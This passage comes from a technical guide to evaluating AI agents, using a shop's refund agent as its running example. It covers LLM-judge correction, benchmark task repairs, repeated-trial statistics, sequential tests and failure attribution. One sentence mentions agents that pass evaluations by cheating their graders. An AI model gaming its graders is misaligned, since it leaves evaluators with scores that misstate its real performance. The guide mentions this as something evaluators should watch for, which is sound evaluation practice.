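Husain recommends treating a judge as a classifier, like the program that sorts the shop's messages. People label about 100 outputs as pass or fail, and the team uses some of them to improve the judge's instructions and the rest to test the judge. Moreira would start with 20 labels and work towards 100.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. If 90% of trials are good, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but never finds a fault. It is more informative to report the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of good trials that the judge passes, and the true-negative rate (TNR), which is the share of bad trials that it fails. The judge that passes everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of zero.

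With these rates, a team can correct the judge's score. If θ is the true share of good trials, the judge passes a fraction TPR of those and, by mistake, a fraction 1 − TNR of the others. The pass rate q that the team observes is therefore

q = θ · TPR + (1 − θ) · (1 − TNR)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models. Suppose the shop's judge passes 80% of trials, with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 60%. The corrected rate is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%, because the judge wrongly passed enough bad conversations to raise the rate by about seven points.

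With these two rates, the judge overstates any true success rate below about 89% and understates any above it. If the agent really succeeds 98% of the time on a regression set, the measured rate would be about 94%, and the team might look for faults that do not exist. The formula also multiplies every difference by TPR + TNR − 1, so a true improvement of ten points appears as 5.5.

The labels limit how accurate the correction can be. Suppose the shop measured the two rates on 60 good and 40 bad trials, and the judge then graded 500 more. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 60% to 86%. Running the judge on more trials would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels. In one of their examples, with a somewhat better TNR, it takes about 200 labels to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide, even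 with unlimited judged trials. They suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the remaining labels for whichever group, good or bad, contributes more to the uncertainty.

Comparing two versions of an agent is riskier, because the judge may not be equally reliable on both. For example, a new version might be no better than the old one but write more polished messages, so that the judge catches only 40% of its bad conversations. The observed pass rate then rises from 80% to about 85%. If the team corrects the new rate with the old TNR of 60%, the result is 83%, and the false gain grows from about five points to ten.

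Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found cases like this in simulations and in real data from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one. Fiedler recommends checking TPR + TNR − 1 for each model separately, where zero means the judge's verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, one judge had a value of 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. When the value is that low, it is better to distrust the judge, whatever formula the team applies. For the shop, this means labelling some new transcripts after any edit that changes how the agent writes.

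### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers build graders with a tool called EvalGen. The developers often did not know what they wanted before they started labelling, although the process described above assumes that people do. Most worked on a program that extracted the names of well-known people, places and companies from 100 tweets. They graded its outputs with a thumbs up or down, while EvalGen wrote candidate graders and selected those that best matched their grades.

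The developers changed their standards as they graded, which the paper calls "criteria drift". Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. People need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria, which the paper describes as a catch-22.

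People can also mean different things by the same words. Several people wanted "no hashtags" in the results, but one meant that the program should ignore #Nike altogether, and another that it should list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second person.

The study was small. Each developer had at most 40 minutes, usually on a toy problem with no agent involved, so it cannot show whether criteria settle after days of work. Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond beginners' first attempts. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed language models' answers over three rounds continued to disagree, merged detailed criteria into a few general impressions and favoured long answers with many references, whether or not the references were good. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement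 in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that built a teaching chatbot and asked experts to revise its draft criteria. The experts then compared the chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's ratings and disagreed with some of the ratings.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the same people rated research ideas in two waves, and the second wave included some ideas they had already rated. Any change in those repeated ratings had to come from the raters, so the researchers could subtract it before judging whether the new ideas were better. The shop could copy this method by keeping 20 old transcripts and mixing them, unmarked, into each new batch. If its specialists now fail conversations that they passed in spring, their standards have risen, and the shop needs to review the older labels before using them to check a judge.

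Moreira recommends giving one expert the final word on doubtful cases. This keeps labels consistent, but it can hide disagreements that the two-expert test would reveal. A sensible order is to have two people grade independently, then rewrite the tasks they disagree on, and leave only any cases still in doubt to one person.

### The cost of faulty tasks

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on its hardest level and later 95%, with no change to the model. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, replacing their standard harness with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. The change of harness accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The older Opus 4.1, however, scored almost ten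 points lower with Claude Code than with the original harness.

The grading errors affected nine tasks. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within the range that those runs suggested. When all three runs gave the same number, the range was a single value, so tiny rounding differences counted as errors. Anthropic mentions a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Some task instructions could also be read in more than one way. The developers accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and removed the ninth because the dataset it needed was no longer online.

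Nobody had noticed these faults earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark appeared, and weak agents fail badly graded tasks anyway. As agents improve, faulty tasks make up a larger share of the remaining failures, so a team should reread failures most carefully when scores are high. It should also reread some passes, because reviewing failures alone can only raise the score and misses agents that pass by cheating their graders.

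Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, needed larger repairs. In version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0:

- Nine tasks depended on outside software or websites that had changed since the benchmark's release.
- Eight allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution.
- Others had instructions that did not match their tests. One asked for a database query in PostgreSQL and tested for a different dialect, Spark SQL.

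After the repairs, at least one agent could solve every task. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. Faulty tasks seem to have held most agents back to a similar degree. They therefore probably matter less to a team choosing between models than to one that will release its agent only above a fixed score. Rankings can still change, though, as when corrections to τ²-bench's airline tasks moved one model past another.

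Such repairs are ongoing, and version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time. The project now numbers its versions according to what users must do with old results. A change to the tasks or the agent's environment requires running the trials again, a change to a grader requires regrading the stored trials, and a change to the documentation leaves the old results valid. The shop could adopt the same rule. If it extends the return window to 60 days, it has to rerun its refund tasks, but if it only finds that a grader rejects "$64" and accepts "$64.00", it can regrade last week's transcripts in a few seconds.

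## How many tasks and repeats does a comparison need?

With sound tasks and graders, the shop can compare two versions of its agent. Suppose the agent passes 40 of 50 tasks with the old prompt and 42 with a new one. The new prompt may be better, the agent may have had a lucky run, or these 50 tasks may happen to suit the new prompt. How well the developers can tell these explanations apart depends on how many tasks they use and how often they repeat each one.

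### Scoring repeated trials

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that have to be consistent. A programmer can ask for five versions of a function and keep the one that works. The shop cannot make five attempts at a refund and keep the best, because a wrong payment has already gone out.

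Developers estimate both measures from a larger number of trials. If the agent succeeds in c of m trials of a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The second formula is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. The first subtracts the share that contain only failures from 1. The score for an eval set is the average over its tasks. With seven successes in ten trials, pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, and pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Cubing the 70% success rate would give 34% for pass^3, and this shortcut overstates the result on average because the 70% is itself uncertain.

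Two agents can both average a 75% success rate but differ in consistency. If one succeeds 75% of the time on every task, its pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%. If the other always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 50% of the time on the rest, its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125)/2, or 56%. The second is easier to manage because the shop can find the unreliable kinds of request and send them to a human.

Real agents are usually uneven in this way. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others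 almost never.

### Why repeats cannot replace tasks

The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the true success rate. To derive it, let p_i be the agent's chance of success on task i. Tasks differ in difficulty, so a randomly drawn task contributes a variance of Var(p_i). A single trial of that task adds a variance of p_i(1 − p_i), which averaging over m trials divides by m. The two variances add up, and averaging over n independent tasks divides the sum by n:

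Var(score) = ( Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)] / m ) / n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Wang (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025) calls the variance's two parts data noise and prediction noise, and credits Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) with applying the split to language models. For agents, "task noise" and "trial noise" are clearer names.

Repeats reduce only the trial noise. The table shows the effect for the uneven agent described above, which has Var(p_i) = 0.0625 and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] = 0.125.

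| Tasks | Trials per task | Total trials | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.9 |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.9 |

Even unlimited repeats of 50 tasks leave a larger error than one trial each of 500 tasks. The repeats precisely measure how the agent does on those 50 tasks, but not how it would do on the customers' other requests. Wang illustrates this with two models that always give the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. Repeating the test would produce the same result every time, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

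Task noise does not matter if the shop is only checking whether the agent still handles a fixed list of cases, as in a regression eval. The formula, like Hoeffding's inequality, assumes that tasks are sampled randomly and independently, so ten variants of one late return provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

### Comparing two versions

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. A common target is 80% power with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, which puts a factor of (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, in the sample-size formula. Suppose an edit lowers the refund agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, about the size of a drop that Anthropic missed in April 2026. If the shop tests each version once on its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks per version is

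n = 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

Pairing, which means giving both versions the same tasks, reduces this number. The developers then look at the difference on each task, and tasks on which the versions agree cancel out. If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, the old one alone passes 6.5% and the new one alone passes 3.5%, so

n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 860

The shop needs 860 tasks and 1,720 trials in total, compared with about 5,900 trials without pairing.

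A disagreement rate of 10% is realistic only for a fairly steady agent. Two runs of the uneven agent would disagree on 25% of tasks even without an edit. Wang's rule of thumb, derived from more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. At an 80% success rate, the variance is 0.16, which would raise the requirement to about 1,400 tasks.

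By the same rule, a paired comparison on 50 tasks has a standard error of 5.7 points. The shop's improvement from 40 passes to 42 is four points, so it is very weak evidence for the new prompt. The difference would have to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant, and an edit would need a true effect of about 16 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. A starting set of 20 to 50 tasks is enough to detect large early improvements but not a three-point regression.

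Repeats are more useful for a paired comparison than for estimating a single score. When the same tasks are hard for both versions, pairing cancels most of the task noise, leaving mainly trial noise, which repeats reduce. Wang found this pattern in most evals. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must typically be about 11 points to be significant without pairing or repeats. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four.

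How much repeats help depends on what the edit does. If it makes the agent slightly less reliable everywhere, ten trials of one task are nearly as informative as one trial each of ten tasks, and the shop saves the work of writing new tasks. If it completely breaks 3% of tasks and doesn't affect the rest, the shop still needs about 250 tasks, no matter how many times it repeats each one, because a smaller set may contain too few of the broken ones.

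### How much scores vary between identical runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured trial noise by running 12 configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 trials in total. The configurations combined three models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. A team that ran each version once could easily mistake a difference of two or three points for progress.

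Scores still varied between runs at temperature zero, although that setting should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. One agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to hardware rounding and the way servers batch requests. Setting the temperature to zero can also change how an agent performs. With one model and harness, it reduced the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

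Small differences grow because the model reads its own earlier output at every step. In two runs of one task at temperature zero, the model's first 93 tokens (word fragments) were identical. It then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

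At the median level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures include only trial noise, so they apply to the same 500 tasks, not to software problems in general. For the agent with the 34.4% success rate, the formula for a single score gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. Its standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so trial noise accounts for only about half the variance.

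Reporting only the best run hides this variation. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best runs of an expense-reimbursement task, but Qwen's other runs scored lower.

### Noise from the machines

Repeating trials does not remove an error that affects all of them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports, for example, that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing environment. Anthropic's servers stopped a task the moment it exceeded the recommended memory, whereas the leaderboard's servers allowed short peaks.

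Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit. The results had two phases:

- Between the strict limit and three times that limit, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed. Most of the interrupted trials would have failed anyway.
- Between three times the limit and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points and success rose by almost four. The extra memory allowed the agent to use methods that had been impossible before.

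The total gain was six points, more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves and need little memory. The limit therefore partly determines which AI model looks better.

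The effect of extra memory depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten trials each, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below three points unless the set-ups are known to match. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, possibly because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this.

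Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks are scored. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of technical difficulties. Leaving out 4.6% of the tasks makes the score on the full set uncertain by up to 4.6 points.

The refund agent needs little memory, but a slow test copy of the payment system could have the same effect. If the shop tests the old version on Monday and the new one during an outage on Tuesday, pairing the tasks will not help. The shop should alternate the two versions on the same machines and count infrastructure errors separately from the agent's failures.

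### Stopping a test early

Large comparisons are expensive. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, cite costs of $715 to $935 for one pass over SWE-bench Verified with three frontier models. At $715 each, the 36 runs needed to detect a one-point improvement would cost about $26,000 per version.

A sequential test saves money by checking the results after every trial and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Abraham Wald's classic version to agents. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each success subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. The agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. These limits keep the risk of failing a good agent at about 5% and the risk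 of passing a bad one at about 10%. The test can end in a pass after 20 straight successes or in a fail after five straight failures.

The developers have to fix the limits in advance. If they ran an ordinary significance test after every trial and stopped at the first significant result, they would get false alarms far more than 5% of the time. They also have to run the tasks in random order, since a series of easy tasks at the start could end the test too soon.

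For these settings, Bhardwaj gives an average of 52 trials if the agent has not regressed and 34 if it has, compared with 109 for a fixed-size test. The 34 appears to be a mistake, because the paper's formula gives about 54. A standard fixed-size test needs about 100 trials, so the saving is roughly half whether or not the agent has regressed.

The paper's headline result is that the sequential test used 78% fewer trials than the fixed test, stopping after 22 on average instead of 100. This result comes from a set of experiments with 7,605 trials and five models, which cost $227 in total. However, the agents in this comparison passed every time, and an agent that never fails always reaches the passing limit in the smallest possible number of trials. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many trials the test would save with agents that sometimes fail. There was also no regression for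 either test to detect, and the paper reports a power of zero for both.

Bhardwaj also proposes behavioural fingerprints, which reduce each transcript to 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what it cost. A statistical test compares the average fingerprints of two versions. This method detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time according to the results table, or 79% according to the text elsewhere. Since success rates had not fallen, these changes may have been harmless. The shop could use a changed fingerprint to choose which transcripts to read, but it isn't evidence that the agent has become worse. Most trials were very short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, and the experiments with deliberately damaged agents are still in preparation.

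### Stopping a trial early

EarlyEval shortens individual trials instead. In one example, a coding agent made the correct change at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps testing it. Shi and colleagues trained two programs on past transcripts with known outcomes, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Both programs run after every step of a new trial, and the trial ends as soon as either makes a prediction with high enough confidence.

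On SWE-bench Verified, this method stopped about 35% of trials early and predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly. It saved 26% of all steps and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. The resulting ranking of 16 agents had a correlation of 0.991 with the ranking from full runs, and only three agents moved, by one place each.

These results are less encouraging for a team editing a harness. The 16 agents used different models in the same harness, so the prediction programs had already been trained on runs from that harness. On TerminalBench, when Shi and colleagues removed the tested agent's harness from the training data, the saving fell to 17.7% of steps and the average error in the scores rose to two points. A high rank correlation among different models also does not show that the method can separate two similar versions, because an error of one or two points could hide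 the whole difference between them. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for quick feedback during development and full runs for final scores.

The saving also improves precision only modestly. If cost is proportional to steps, a 26% saving allows about 35% more trials, which reduces the standard error by about 14%. Another reason for the shop to be cautious is that a refund trial can go wrong at its last step, when the agent makes the payment.

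### Dividing the budget

A team that tries many edits does not need to measure each one with the same precision. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, studied automated searches in which one language model proposes new harnesses for another. In each search, the model made 80 proposals, and 300 tasks were available for evaluating them, with separate tasks for the final test. The benchmarks covered question answering, fact checking and following instructions.

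Their method, EvalAlloc, divides the evaluation into three stages:

1. It runs the first ten harnesses on all 300 tasks and identifies the informative ones, which some harnesses pass and others fail.
2. It runs each later harness on only 60 tasks. Of these, 54 are the same for every harness, and a statistical model estimates the score on the full 300.
3. After the search, it compares the candidates in four rounds, with more tasks and fewer candidates each time. The last eight run on all 300 tasks.

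EvalAlloc used about half as many trials as evaluating every harness in full. Its average test score was 70.8% in one search program, compared with 69.7% for full evaluation, and 72.3% compared with 70.9% in the other. These results suggest that halving the number of trials reduces quality little or not at all. They do not show that EvalAlloc finds better harnesses, because each setting had only three runs and the differences between runs were often larger than these gains. The financial saving can be smaller than the saving in trials, because informative tasks and good harnesses tend to use more tokens. In one search program, EvalAlloc used 52% of the trials but 65% of the tokens.

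Choosing informative tasks helped more than testing both harnesses on the same tasks. Luo and colleagues measured how often 60 tasks correctly ranked two harnesses whose full scores differed by at most three points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Separate random tasks for each harness gave the right order 62.6% of the time, the same random tasks for both 64.9%, and the same informative tasks for both 73.2%. Even the best method was wrong for more than a quarter of these pairs, so the final stage needs more trials. Leaving out that stage lowered the average test score by 1.7 points.

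To follow the same plan by hand, the shop could run each edit once on the same 60 tasks, then run the two or three best versions several times on every task. The winner's score would still tend to be too high, as it is for a classifier chosen on validation data. The shop should also run its regression eval, because a set of informative tasks leaves out everything that all earlier versions passed, so an edit could break ordinary refunds without lowering the score.

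## How can a failure be traced to the prompt, the planner or a tool?

A customer pays $64 for a kettle with a list price of $80 and returns it, and the shop's agent refunds $80. The transcript shows two possible causes. The "look up order" tool returned the list price in a field called "amount" and the price paid in a field called "net". The agent then skipped "check policy", which would have returned the rule that refunds are limited to what the customer paid. The developers could rename the fields, make the planner always check the policy, or put the rule in the prompt. The right fix depends on what caused the wrong payment.

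### Tests in order of cost

The test that takes the least work is a contract test, which calls one tool directly, without a model, and compares the reply with a written specification. For "look up order", it would request a known order and check the fields and amounts, then check the error message for an order that does not exist. Here the test would probably pass, because both amounts are correct. It would fail only if the specification required "amount" to mean the price paid. A contract test of "issue refund" could also check that the tool rejects refunds above that price, a limit that would have stopped the $80 refund whatever its cause.

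A decision test gives the model a stored transcript up to a chosen point and asks only for the next action. Developers then check whether the agent picks the right tool with the right arguments. In the kettle example, the transcript would end with the reply from "look up order", and the expected action would be "check policy". Each trial needs only one model call, so 20 trials may cost no more than one or two full conversations. If the agent skips the policy check in most trials, the developers have reproduced the fault. They can then change one item in the stored transcript, such as a field name, and run the test again.

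Checks of tool calls can miss what the agent says. *Regression Tests for kagent Agents with agentevals* (Moore, 2026) examines a library with four ways of comparing a transcript with a reference. Three compare only the tool calls. The strictest also compares the number of messages and their speakers, but none compares the agent's wording. In the kettle case, all four would miss the agent's offer of $80, and their results would depend only on the tool calls. Moore also found that the logs stored some of the agent's own tool calls under the role "user". A program that used this label to identify the speaker would attribute the agent's actions to the customer.

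A planner test replaces the real tools with simulated ones that return fixed replies, then runs the agent on the whole request. If the agent skips the policy check even when the replies are clear, the planner is faulty. If the agent refunds $64 with clear replies but $80 with the real tool's recorded replies, the real tool's replies caused the error. An agent system can have both faults at once.

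Developers can also simulate the model instead of the tools. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes tests that feed scripted model replies to the harness and check how it responds. The shop could script a reply that orders a refund before the customer has said "yes", and check that the harness blocks the refund. The paper recommends the "test pyramid" from ordinary software engineering, with many quick tests at the base and a few end-to-end tests at the top. It presents case studies as evidence but does not measure how the approach compares with development without such tests.

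An end-to-end test runs the complete conversation against a working copy of the shop's systems. It shows how often customers would receive $80 and whether a fix prevents this. It cannot identify the cause, because a bad plan and a misleading tool reply lead to the same refund.

Ablations and swaps usually need the most runs, because each altered version must be tested end to end enough times to reveal a difference. They can find faults nobody suspected, as in April 2026, when Anthropic used ablation to find a harmful line in a prompt. A swap can be more informative than a removal. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of about 10,000 transcripts in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. If the shop removed its planner and scores rose, the planner might be producing bad plans. Replacing the planner's plan with one written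 by a refund specialist would show whether a good plan helps.

### Why parts that pass separately can fail together

The developers can separate the two suspicious steps by running the decision test in four versions. They change the field names, add the policy check's result, do both, or do neither. Suppose they run each version 20 times and count how often the agent offers the correct $64.

| Stored transcript | Fields "amount" and "net" | Fields "list price" and "price paid" |
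|---|---|---|
| Without the policy check | 4 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| With the policy check | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In this invented example, the agent usually fails only when the field names are confusing and the policy check is also missing. Testing the tool and planner separately can easily miss this combination. The contract test passes because the tool returns the right numbers, and a planner test may pass because its simulated tools use clearer names.

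The table also shows how an ablation can mislead. Without the policy check, the agent makes 14 fewer correct offers out of 20 with the old field names, but only one fewer with the new names. A team that ran this ablation after renaming the fields might conclude that the check was useless and remove it. The agent could then start offering wrong refunds again after the next confusing change to the tool.

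*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between components. The study examined optimisers, which are language models that read an agent's failed transcripts and edit its harness. One optimiser wrote a hook, a piece of code that runs automatically at a fixed point, to rescue runs that stopped too early. The idea was reasonable, but the hook returned its output in a form that the rest of the harness rejected. The error appeared in 13 of 50 validation runs, and the optimiser detected it only in the next round.

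### What open-source projects test

Developers of open-source agents mostly test the parts that behave predictably. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. Developers devoted more than 70% of their testing effort to tools and workflows, less than 5% to planning by the model, and about 1% to prompts.

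This imbalance is partly sensible, since tools are easy to test and give repeatable results. Because the study covered unit tests, which check small pieces of code, it would miss teams that check their prompts with eval sets. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly at 157 projects and found conventional tests in 87.3% and evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests in 49.7%. Tests for failures that develop over several tool calls, like the kettle refund, were rare. These counts don't show whether the tests catch faults.

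*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly developers test ten widely used agents. It focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a requested tool call and passes its arguments on. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines of this code. When the researchers inserted small artificial faults, the tests detected 34% of them on average, ranging from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code.

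Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, a test generator that uses the contracts between components. The contracts specify which data each component expects, what must happen first and how the components interact. They clearly help. HarnessTester missed most of the 250 known bugs, but it detected 43, compared with two for the best general-purpose generator. It also found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, of which developers had confirmed 69 when the paper appeared.

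### Diagnosing failures by reading transcripts

The shop could ask a language model to read the transcript and name the faulty step, instead of running more tests. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for measuring how well this works. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts annotated 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. This took 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15–30% of their annotations. The best automatic methods correctly identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

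Newer models do only modestly better. *ReCast* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the same dataset and a second one. When these models read the transcripts step by step, they found the right step in 11–32% of cases, depending on the model and the data. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that every method it compared was markedly worse at identifying the right step than at identifying the right agent.

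Wang and colleagues avoided uncertain human labels by creating the faults themselves. They inserted one fault into each of many successful transcripts of coding agents and kept the 1,354 cases in which the fault made the run fail. A language model then read each transcript, and its first guess at the faulty layer of the harness was right in 62.0% of cases. It named the exact step in 36.9% of cases, and either that step or a neighbouring one in 57.3%.

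The results depended strongly on the type of fault. The model located corrupted tool arguments in 95.6% of cases but came within one step of a repeated retry in only 3.7%. Similarly, a reader would probably notice a wrong account number in a call to "issue refund" but would find it much harder to locate a fault spread over several similar steps.

Evaluators can also use transcripts to sort many failures into categories. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 types of failure this way in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their dataset has more than 1,600 annotated transcripts. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 42% of the failures were due to faulty specifications, 37% to misalignment between agents and 21% to inadequate verification.

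Such categories can show a team where to look, but they do not establish causes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues also found verification failures in many successful runs. Likewise, the kettle transcript shows that the agent skipped the policy check and then paid too much, but not that it would have paid the right amount if it had checked.

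### Replaying a failure with one change

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about the cause needs an experiment. The developers should restore the agent and its environment to a point during the failed run, change one thing in the history, and let the agent continue. Several systems work roughly this way:

- *DoVer* (2025) turns a suspected cause into an edit at the suspected step, then runs the agent again to see whether the result improves.
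- *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces individual steps and looks for a minimal change that repairs the run.
- *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the agent choose a step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. It can also divide responsibility among steps that act together, as the confusing field names and the missing check do in the kettle example.

If the shop corrects the transcript and restarts the agent from a point after the payment, the database will still contain an $80 refund that contradicts the corrected transcript. No real conversation would produce that contradiction, so the developers need to restart before the payment or correct the database as well.

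Restoring the exact state is also harder than it seems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state diverged from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies with one another didn't reveal the problem, because they all agreed. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that as well removed every difference.

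The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final scores never changed, so its practical importance for agents is unclear. For the shop, the missing item could be the date. If the developers restored an order delivered 29 days earlier but let the clock advance two days, the refund would fall outside the 30-day limit.

VERSE, which Wang and colleagues built, gives optimisers several tools for such experiments. One of these, trace minimisation, looks for a small set of steps that still reproduces the failure. It runs only the selected steps in a fresh environment and checks whether the same tests fail. In one example, the original transcript had 103 steps and failed 14 tests. Two shorter versions failed only five of those tests, so the system rejected them. It accepted a third version with 12 steps that failed all 14.

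Minimisation cut the median length of 298 failed transcripts from 129 steps to eight. This makes a failure much easier to read, but the remaining steps did not necessarily cause it. In this study, the agent continued on its own after the selected actions, so it could have made the same mistake again.

The replay tool reruns a recorded failure to check whether it is reproducible. If it is, the perturbation tool removes or replaces one step and replays the rest. If the failure disappears, it depended on that step. A separate verification tool tests a draft repair on up to three tasks and counts a task as fixed only if it passes twice.

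Wang and colleagues inserted 3,868 faults into successful transcripts to test whether single steps matter. The faults caused 35.7% of the runs to fail. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused failure in 44–50% of cases, compared with 6.7% for faults in the context. In a separate test with pairs of faults, 81.0% of runs failed, more than with either fault alone.

The researchers also changed failed transcripts at the steps the model had identified as causes of failure. One change turned 50.3% of the failures into successes, and up to five changes raised this to 67.1%. These rates may partly reflect luck, because the same agent had solved each of these tasks in another run.

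### Why rereading cannot remove ambiguity

Suppose a call to "issue refund" fails and the log contains only "error". The harness should retry the call if the payment system timed out, but retrying won't help if the agent sent the wrong order number. If either cause could have produced this log, even a perfect reader would sometimes choose the wrong fix.

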